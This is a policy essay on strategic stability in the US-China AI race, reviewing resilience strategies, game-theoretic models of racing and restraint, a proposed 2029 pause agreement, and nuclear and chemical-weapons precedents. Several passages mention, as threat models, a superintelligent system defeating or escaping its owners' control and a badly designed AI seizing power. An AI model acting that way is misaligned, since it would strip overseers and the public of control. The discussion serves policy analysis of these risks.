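1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally commit themselves not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. They would also coordinate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
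2. **Intelligence and awareness.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, so that it could attribute attacks and see which capabilities were advancing fastest.
3. **Continued investment.** It would spend enough on developing and applying AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. **Resilience across society.** It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities, greatly improve cybersecurity, and prepare essential services to keep working when damaged.

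Mazarr considers the last element the most important. It is meant to preserve a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished for an attack made possible by superintelligence. He admits that the pledges in the first element could not solve the problem alone, because the two governments trust each other too little.

The third element could lead to a race. Two states can both avoid falling decisively behind if they stay roughly level, but neither can measure the gap well, so a cautious government will want a margin for error. If both governments want one, each will try to get ahead of the other.

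In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan for the United States that is closer to purely national. In nuclear strategy, a force rides out an attack if it survives and can still respond. The plan is to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AI progresses, and to keep its options open afterwards. They do not aim to win the race or to slow it.

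According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique, the strategy includes a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a national intelligence centre for AI. The critic thinks it is contradictory to doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI but expect the state to spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them. The two tasks differ, though, because building, testing and deploying a new missile or drone leaves more traces than improving a model's general ability. Cyber weapons leave far fewer traces than missiles or drones, so the objection is strongest for them.

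States have reasons to adopt many resilience measures even without a rival. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Secure software and backup systems reduce those losses whoever causes them. Resilience is therefore more likely than MAIM to arise from self-interest, because MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects exposed. Self-interest may still not produce enough resilience, because private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist slower or costlier work for a national benefit.

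In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, resilience might raise the restrained state's worst payoff from 0 to 1 and cut the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3, because the racer could no longer subjugate its rival. These changes would turn the game into the stag hunt with a threshold of one half, without an agreement between the two states.

However, the reward for racing alone has to fall below 4, the value of mutual restraint. If it fell only to 4.5, racing alone would do less harm but would still be rational. The would-be racer also has to know that the reward has fallen.

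### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller identifies three ways to avert an attack on AI development. A state can protect its facilities, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rival enough that attacking looks worse than leaving things as they are.

Protection includes interceptors, concealment, hardened buildings and spare capacity. The state pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever remains undefended. Threats may cost less, and nuclear arsenals probably already discourage a large missile attack on either country's data centres. But a threat to answer limited sabotage with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and no threat works well against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its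 own AI industry to destroy the leader's.

Reassurance matters because states sometimes attack out of desperation, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. To reassure its rivals, the leading state could share technology, allow more transparency, or leave its AI facilities vulnerable so that others could punish it for misusing its lead.

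A government cannot fully pursue all three approaches because they conflict. Hardening a data centre removes the reassurance that rivals drew from its vulnerability. Sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious while helping it attack, and forces strong enough to retaliate can look like forces for a first strike. Mueller thinks that many resilience measures avoid these conflicts because they provide little offensive power, and that better attribution of covert attacks is plainly desirable.

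That is true of attacks with ordinary weapons, but a rival may fear the AI project itself. A bunker around a data centre protects whatever the data centre is producing, and *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. Securing a power grid, a hospital network or a missile submarine is less alarming because it helps a state survive its rival's AI without doing much to help it build a more powerful one. This is close to the kind of protection Jervis favoured.

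Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller also want to protect the AI industry, because exposed facilities invite sabotage. The choice may also be less stark for the United States. Mueller points out that its AI industry is so large, with so much duplication and so many private owners, that it would be difficult to make it vulnerable enough to reassure anyone.

### What leaders believe

A resilient state could still come under attack from a rival with mistaken beliefs about AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes war games about the AI race in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the front-runner from deploying radically transformative AI. Players do not have to live with the results, so the games are better evidence that people think of attacking than of how often real leaders would do it.

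American intelligence agencies concluded in their March 2026 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

Mazarr replies that neither American officials nor the Chinese experts he cites expect a sudden defeat, and that the Americans assume they are ahead and can stay there. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, is consistent with this view. It concludes that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. Mueller adds that China may be content to let the Americans develop AGI first and then put the technology to better use, in which case it would rather steal American research than destroy it.

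These replies describe present beliefs, which could change quickly. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single profound threshold in AI might change them, but he expects progress to be visibly uneven, which should calm leaders on both sides. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely even if leaders believe their chances of success have improved, because few political aims would justify the risk. He worries more that in a crisis or the early days of a war, each side will fear that the other is about to strike first.

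Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He admits that the American government has little influence here compared with companies that attract investment by overselling that potential.

A secret backup system protects its owner but cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it. Nuclear powers hide the positions of their submarines but let everyone know they exist. For AI, a government could similarly publicise exercises in which its ministries and power companies keep working through a simulated attack, without revealing which systems they rely on.

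### Whether a faster race would be safer

If mistaken beliefs are the danger, shortening the period in which governments have to guess might help. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes this case in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or what it intends. Her precedent is the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

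Kreps wants development to be faster and more open. Governments would need enough information to follow each other's progress, drawn from published test results, the scale of computing and disclosures about models. She does not ask for inspections or for companies to publish everything. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate crises and to warn them how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. States could run their own systems but agree on common methods for testing assumptions and reporting results. She acknowledges that a state that opened up alone might put itself at a disadvantage.

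Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the speed of the race is itself dangerous. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage notes that governments had years during the Cold War to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and build habits of military dialogue, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Automated forces might start a "flash war", escalating before any human understood what was happening.

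Faster progress also makes intelligence about a rival go out of date sooner. If cyber capabilities double every eight months, as AISI first estimated, a government with information six months old would underestimate its rival by a factor of about 1.7. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the factor is about 2.4. A faster race would shorten the period of ambiguity but make the ambiguity worse while it lasted, unless openness improved even faster.

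Kreps is more persuasive about openness than about speed. Competition gives companies and governments reasons to keep secrets, so the race she wants to accelerate may destroy the transparency her argument needs. Brundage's evidence that developers cut corners comes from AI companies under real competitive pressure, though not from armies, whereas the use of AGI as a shared guide to crises is still a hope.

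### Gradual or sudden advantage

Resilient Equilibrium assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Mazarr thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where it does help, scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products, which will often take years. No state would then gain complete dominance all at once, and its rival would have time to adapt.

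Others share parts of this view. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls AI "spiky" and describes a continuous revolution already under way. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical power, because the state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost.

Evidence from late 2026 supports the claim of unevenness. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. There are also delays in application, even in software. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases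 by only 30 per cent.

The claim that progress will be slow has held up less well. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Recent forecasts are closer to Brundage's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If such AI did arrive that soon, the small steps could follow one another too quickly for a rival to adapt between them.

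Uneven progress can also be destabilising, depending on which ability comes first. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Even so, the improvement took only one generation of models. Cyberattacks need no factories or clinical trials, so the delays Mazarr relies on are shortest in one of the fields that matter most to a rival's security.

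*Analytical Evaluation Report* argues against the Rideout strategy that if AI began to improve itself at machine speed, resilience might only postpone a state's irrelevance. For a nuclear power, becoming irrelevant would still not mean being conquered. Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, although he thinks a shorter timeline could cause more panic. But the argument does depend on the weaker state having protected its forces before a sudden advance, because decoys and new delivery systems take time to build.

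China has a smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, so a sudden American lead in AI might frighten it into sabotage if it doubted that its missiles would survive an attack. If the United States wanted stability through resilience, it would have reason to welcome better protection for China's missiles, as McNamara did for Soviet ones.

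## The case that stability must be negotiated

Resilience makes defeat less damaging, but a state that is safe from conquest could still gain a great deal by reaching AGI first. Advocates of negotiation argue that, because of this incentive, rivals left to themselves settle into a race, an equilibrium that leaves both worse off than joint restraint would. Neither can stop alone without losing ground, they argue, so both must agree to stop together, on terms each can verify.

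### How both sides come to race

Abraham and colleagues model how this happens. In their model, two governments each choose once between a baseline and an accelerated AI programme. *A* and *B* are the payoffs for reaching AGI first and second, *x* is a cautious country's chance of being first against an accelerating rival, and *c* is the loss both countries suffer if either accelerates.

If the rival accelerates, the government will suffer *c* whatever it does, so caution makes it no safer. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from *x* to one half, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This gain is always positive, so if both governments expect a race, racing is an equilibrium, however dangerous it is.

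Against a cautious rival, accelerating pays only if this advantage exceeds *c*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

When both powers accelerate, neither gains anything. Each has an even chance of being first, as it would if both had been cautious, but both now suffer *c*.

The finding that a race is always an equilibrium assumes that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this as one of the assumptions later work could change. If a second racer made catastrophe much more likely, a government that feared catastrophe might hold back even while its rival raced. They also cite evidence that the United States cares more about building frontier models and China more about spreading their use. If so, the two countries would not be competing for exactly the same thing.

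### Why repetition may not help

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, and repetition often makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. If two players expect to meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, each can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate later, a result called the folk theorem. This fails if both know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Since both will defect then regardless, the threat of retaliation cannot deter defection in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect from the first.

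AGI fits neither case, because it arrives only once but at an unknown time. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries play in rounds until it arrives. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive in a given round, and both countries collect a return from ordinary AI progress. Each receives *C* if both are cautious and *D* if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone receives *F*. If each country has to keep the pace it chose at the start, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

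(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* < [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*C* − *F*)

The left side is the net gain from accelerating alone in the single-round game. The right side is the benefit of caution before AGI arrives, which counts for more when AGI is likely to take many rounds. Repetition makes caution easier to sustain if careful development brings larger benefits during those rounds, and harder if accelerating alone does, perhaps by winning customers abroad.

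Once the countries can respond to each other, they can retaliate. In one version of the model, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Ignoring interim returns, restraint then holds if *c* is greater than (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The cheater has an advantage only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats, but both countries eventually suffer *c*.

With an advantage of 2 and a *c* of 1, the single-round game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving before the rival reacts, the advantage is worth only 0.2, less than *c*, and restraint holds. At 60 per cent, it is worth 1.2, more than *c*, and restraint fails. The model's assumptions also favour restraint, because each round's odds depend only on that round's choices, so the cheater loses its whole lead once the rival responds. A real breakout could leave the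 cheater months ahead.

A second RAND model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), has a bleaker result. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In equilibrium both countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Proponents of MAIM, by contrast, expect the threat of sabotage to discourage a bid for dominance. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse.

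Repeated interaction probably won't produce stability here, because retaliation requires a later round in which the victim can still act, and a decisive weapon or a successful first strike would prevent that. Each additional round then adds to each side's risk of being overtaken or attacked, with little chance of punishing the side responsible.

Root finds that cooperation is possible only after adding risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that does not do what its makers intend. These risks can discourage racing even when neither country can punish the other, since each would suffer from them whether it won or lost.

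### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Some opponents of racing think those shared dangers are already large enough to change states' incentives. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the two beliefs that motivate a race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is self-defeating, because a state that races would face three dangers one after another.

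A state racing to build superintelligence would have to avoid a war. A rival that shared its beliefs about superintelligence would see the project as a threat to its own existence. If the rival's spies could steal the work, the lead would disappear, and if they could not, the rival would have more reason to attack. The racing state would be safe from attack only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide an enormous project from them, or if they expected to win the race themselves. But it would have no reason to race against rivals who did not understand, and if its rivals expected to win, it would have no time to spare for safety.

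A state that gained a decisive lead would then have to control the system it had built. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat its owner. Gaining such a lead would probably require extremely rapid progress, which would leave very little time to develop ways to control the system.

Finally, an American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could succeed and still end liberal democracy at home. The few people in charge of the AI system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

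Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Whether they are right depends largely on *c* in the model by Abraham and colleagues. The table sets *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, and compares a small danger from acceleration with a larger one.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Expected payoff | Small danger, *c* = 1 | Larger danger, *c* = 3 |
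|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | (*A* + *B*)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* | 5 | 3 |

With the small danger, a country gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (7 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the larger danger, a country does better to stay cautious if its rival does (6 rather than 5), and the game becomes a trust dilemma. The game changes when *c* passes 2. If both governments count a catastrophe as a loss of 20, this happens when they believe that acceleration raises the chance of one by more than 10 percentage points. Only the danger added by acceleration matters in this model, so a government that thought AGI equally deadly at any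 speed would have no reason to go slowly.

Katzke and Futerman try to show that belief in a decisive advantage also makes the danger larger, but it makes the prize larger too. They assume that a state concerned with survival would regard losing control of superintelligence as just as bad as losing the race. If acceleration adds a probability *r* of such a loss of control, a country that accelerates alone wins with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*), compared with one half if both are cautious. With *x* at one quarter, racing gives the better odds of winning unless *r* is more than one-third, however great the prize. The argument therefore works only if the risk of disaster is very high or the disaster is worse than defeat. Human extinction or a nuclear war might be worse than defeat, but a government that feared subjugation above everything might not agree.

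If the game is a trust dilemma, verification does not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The government builds because the first risk is smaller. Inspections that left some chance of cheating could still reverse that decision if they brought the risk of China building it below 10 per cent.

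In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back. The threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint ten times as highly as mutual racing. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but Vaynman and Volpe's warning about dual-use technology gives reason to doubt this.

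### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion by revising a prisoner's dilemma three times. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing have in mind: 3 for each country if both show restraint, 2 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 4 for that country and 0 for the other.

In this argument, the value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A badly designed AI might seize power, or a small group might use an obedient one to do so. Fear of a rival's success might start a war. Repeated disruption could break down social institutions, and people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control without ever deciding to. Supporters of racing often reply that technical research will make AI safe, but at best it addresses only the first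 of these dangers. Preventing the others depends on laws, public debate and agreements, which take time and some openness.

Racing would also hamper technical work on safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

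Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain complete dominance. A small lead might not be enough, and a country that had fallen behind could steal the leading model or sabotage its rival's data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leading country might lose control of the technology before it could use its advantage. Finally they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since cooperation would reduce the risks and might also improve relations. This produces a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is at least one in three.

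The trust dilemma appears only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperation, and those benefits depend on an agreement that works. They ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs seriously. Their first change, a lower value for a mutual race, leaves that order unchanged and so gives neither side a reason to stop. After the second change, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Most of the catastrophes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe could also strike a country that races alone. Counting those dangers, as Abraham and colleagues do, would have made the pair's argument stronger.

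They also question whether China is bound to race. In 2025 they saw little government investment in frontier models, free movement of talent between companies and countries, and many openly released models, none of which they would expect in a race for AGI. An American decision to race could therefore persuade China to start racing too. American intelligence agencies now say China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but even that aim does not require it to stake everything on AGI.

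### What the two governments would sign

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed version of such an agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and does not expect governments to adopt it. The deal has the following terms:

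1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the world stops training new models while negotiations continue, according to a summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*.
2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, and expect to find 98.5 per cent of them.
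3. All these chips go to licensed data centres. Each side may send auditors to the other's sites and install equipment that monitors what the chips are doing.
4. Training resumes under a limit on how capable models may become, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies have to make their research public.
5. In 2035 development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. It restarts in 2040, after those systems have spent several years helping researchers learn to control stronger ones.

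The pause has a time limit because its designers do not think it could last indefinitely. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, gives the reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Political disputes might destroy the agreement. A country could use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips for a secret project, though the AI Futures Project expects this would take more than a decade to succeed. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about the decade estimate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that even during the pause, growing computing power shortens the time a country has to respond to a breakout.

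A deal could also leave the world worse off if it failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a race after a breakdown would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. Plan A tries to address this with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the parties arrange in advance for the chips built under the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or both might build new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. This resembles MAIM, except that the two governments would design the vulnerability together and know what would trigger its use.

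Some advocates of negotiation want stricter terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and halt dangerous advances, while leaving people free to use current AI applications. The coalition would also restrict dangerous AI research, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish much of it. Publishing this research makes it harder for one country to gain a secret lead, but also gives hidden projects the latest methods.

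Plan A explains why China would sign better than it explains why the United States would. China would share American fears about losing control of AI, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would be better for it than the likely result of the race. The United States would be giving up a lead. The scenario assumes an American president wise enough to do this, and Alexander acknowledges that the United States makes only good choices in the story while other countries behave naturally. An American government that valued its lead and thought the danger was low would need a better reason to sign.

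### Whether an agreement would favour the cheater

Many critics object that an agreement restrains only those who keep it. NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, applies this objection to China. It argues that China is behind in both advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain most by slowing everyone else while trying to speed up. NIPP also argues that governments cannot count and cap AI as they can a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over computing power, chip factories and talent.

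The second point is less damaging to Plan A than to a treaty on AI weapons, because the plan includes counting chips and controlling the factories that make them, though it has no comparable way to limit talent. The first point is persuasive if one side can cheat undetected, but that side may not be China. The country with more chips and better researchers might gain more from a secret project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that cooperation does not require a naive view of the rival's intentions, because governments can combine verification with enforcement. If the penalty is worse for a country than complying, careful countries are no longer at a disadvantage. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that few people have worked out penalties strong enough for AGI.

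In the table's small-danger case, a country gains 1 by racing against a cautious rival, so the expected penalty must exceed 1. The actual penalty must then exceed 2 if inspectors have an even chance of detecting the breakout, and 4 if they have a one in four chance. A penalty of 4 is half the difference between winning and losing the race. Sanctions that severe are conceivable, but they usually take years to have an effect, and a country that had already achieved dominance could ignore them, so the penalty has to take effect within the response window. Cutting off or destroying computing power would do that more reliably than a trade embargo, but with a greater risk of war.

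Gan combines these conditions in a model of a voluntary pause. An agreement can hold if each country's gain from it is at least as large as what that country must spend on monitoring to discourage cheating. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so even a well-designed deal would not come about by itself.

### Governments that see different dangers

A harder problem for negotiators is that leaders may disagree about the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree about it. If instead one believes in the small danger shown in the table and the other in the larger one, the sceptical government will accelerate whatever its rival does. The worried government, knowing this, will accelerate too, because it expects a payoff of 3 from racing and only 1 from caution.

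The sceptical government would still gain from a binding agreement, since it expects 6 from mutual caution and 5 from a mutual race. This supports the case for enforcement over persuasion, because the two governments can sign the same treaty without agreeing about AI risk. But the sceptic would gain less if it saw less danger. A government that thought acceleration added no risk would gain nothing, and one that also expected to win the race would lose by signing.

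Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that leaders do not have to believe in every danger. The catastrophes they list rest on different assumptions, so a government that dismisses the idea of AI seizing power may still worry about a preventive attack or about who would control the system at home. They think cooperation is far from unrealistic if the leading countries come to understand these risks. That is a lot to require, because a confident government could easily believe that AGI will bring dominance and that its own country can control it, and these are the beliefs most likely to produce a race.

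A sceptic also has more to fear from a failed deal. Forethought points out that if extinction is already 99 per cent likely, a faster race after a breakdown can hardly raise the risk. But if the risk without a deal is 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would have kept progress fairly slow, a breakdown could raise it greatly. Two governments could therefore agree on how likely a treaty was to fail and still disagree about whether signing it was prudent.

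According to IFP, an American policy institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the United States to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made by September. American companies can slow their own work, but they cannot commit Beijing to do the same, and a US government that still thinks it can win the race may respond to their restraint by pushing them harder.

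## Restraint that arose without a treaty

Rivals have sometimes spared each other for years without a treaty, or with one that nobody could enforce. A common explanation is that they expected to deal with each other again. Advocates of negotiation expect rivals left to themselves to race, and these cases are exceptions.

### Why repetition can make restraint rational

The political scientist Robert Axelrod popularised this idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He had invited researchers to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. It could never outscore the opponent it was playing, but it earned the highest total because it kept up cooperation with most of the other programs and answered each defection in the next round.

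In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each government receives 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. When the game repeats with no known last round, each government also has to consider future rounds. The value it puts on the next round, as a share of the present one, is δ. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

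Each government now holds back until the other races, and then races for good. Permanent restraint is worth 4/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3

A government that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one has no reason to cheat, provided its rival follows the same rule.

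Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If cheating goes undetected for four rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each round, and the condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least about 0.76.

Restraint is harder to sustain when one round can decide the contest. Suppose that if one side races while the other holds back, a single round has a probability *q* of settling the contest for good, so that the cheater receives 5 in every later round. Restraint then requires δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 1/3. If *q* is one half, δ has to be at least two-thirds. If *q* is above two-thirds, no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

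The players in this calculation already know what counts as restraint, but real governments first have to find a limit and let each other know they are observing it. They can do this through tacit bargaining, although Downs and Rocke note in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that states usually combine it with formal bargaining. Schelling argued that rivals who cannot negotiate tend to settle on limits that stand out, such as a river or a complete ban. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" would leave each side guessing how much, where and against whom.

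Signals sent through behaviour are easy to misread. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson list several reasons, including deliberate deception, poor intelligence and a government's imperfect control over its own side. Downs and Rocke simulated states that see each other with some bias. They note that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

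### Mutual nuclear vulnerability

The United States and the Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons against each other, though no treaty forbade it. They were less careful at first. In the early 1950s, American intelligence agencies knew very little about the Soviet Union and warned that it was preparing for war. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) writes in *Cold War in Space* that President Truman's private journals show he seriously considered a first strike while the Soviet Union was still weak.

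The limit that took hold was very simple, and any breach would have been obvious. Once both sides had forces that could survive an attack, the threat of retaliation enforced it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, date mutual assured destruction from the early 1960s, when, they say, much of the American advantage disappeared. American satellite photographs suggest that the two forces were still far from equal. By Muszyński-Sulima's figures, the Soviet Union in the mid-1960s had about a quarter as many intercontinental missiles as the United States and a fifth as many bombers. Each side could be vulnerable to the other without being equally vulnerable, which is relevant to China's smaller arsenal today.

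Both sides refrained from using nuclear weapons while racing to build them. They kept trying to escape the repeated game by making one round decisive. Fujimoto and Benz mention bigger bombs, missiles with several warheads for separate targets, and better defences. Mazarr adds weapons suited to a first strike and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, though he thinks senior leaders always recognised that large nuclear strikes were futile.

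For a short time, the two powers also seemed to show restraint in building weapons. In 1964 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union was not trying to match the American arsenal, apparently because it knew that the United States would detect the attempt and outbuild it. If so, tacit bargaining was working, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American restraint was also partial. Muszyński-Sulima points to a fall in American strategic forces between 1964 and 1965, but only the number of bombers fell, from 1,100 to 800, while the number of missiles rose from 860 to 935.

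The two governments later reinforced this vulnerability with agreements, including the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. New START, which capped US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, but the restraint on nuclear use has so far continued without it.

This precedent supports advocates of resilience more than those who hope the great powers will tacitly slow down AI. The restraint applied only to using the weapon, which both sides kept improving. The powers might similarly avoid attacking each other with AI while they race to develop it, but much of the danger from AI comes from developing it.

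### Gas in the Second World War

Armies used poison gas during much of the First World War, and governments expected its use again in the Second. Britain and Germany both prepared for it, but neither used it against the other's troops. The restraint applied only to the battlefield, since the German government murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps.

The restraint was also partly explicit. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of chemical weapons, and when the war began Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect that limit. But the protocol allowed states to make and store gas, and it provided no inspections or penalties, so states had to enforce the ban themselves.

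Fear of retaliation partly explains the restraint. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not reply in kind. When Stalin feared a German gas attack in 1942, Churchill promised that the Allies would respond with gas. Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) reports that this alarmed the British chiefs of staff, because they could not check whether a Soviet report of such an attack was true. Fear of Allied retaliation also significantly influenced the German armed forces, according to Legro's *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), although a shortage of raw materials had already led Germany to give gas a lower priority.

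Retaliation has trouble explaining why accidents did not end the restraint. Gas worked best as a surprise, so each side had reason to suspect the worst and reply quickly. Legro describes several incidents that led to nothing:

- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jasło, killing some German soldiers. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
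- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid and its aftermath, many of them from the gas. The Allies tried to hide what had happened.
- At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

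Legro argues that the restraint held because neither army wanted to use gas. British officers disliked a technical weapon that complicated the battlefield and brought civilian chemists into their affairs. German commanders planned for fast movement, which gas would have slowed. He argues that an army treats an incident involving a weapon as an accident if it dislikes the weapon and as a provocation if it wants to use it.

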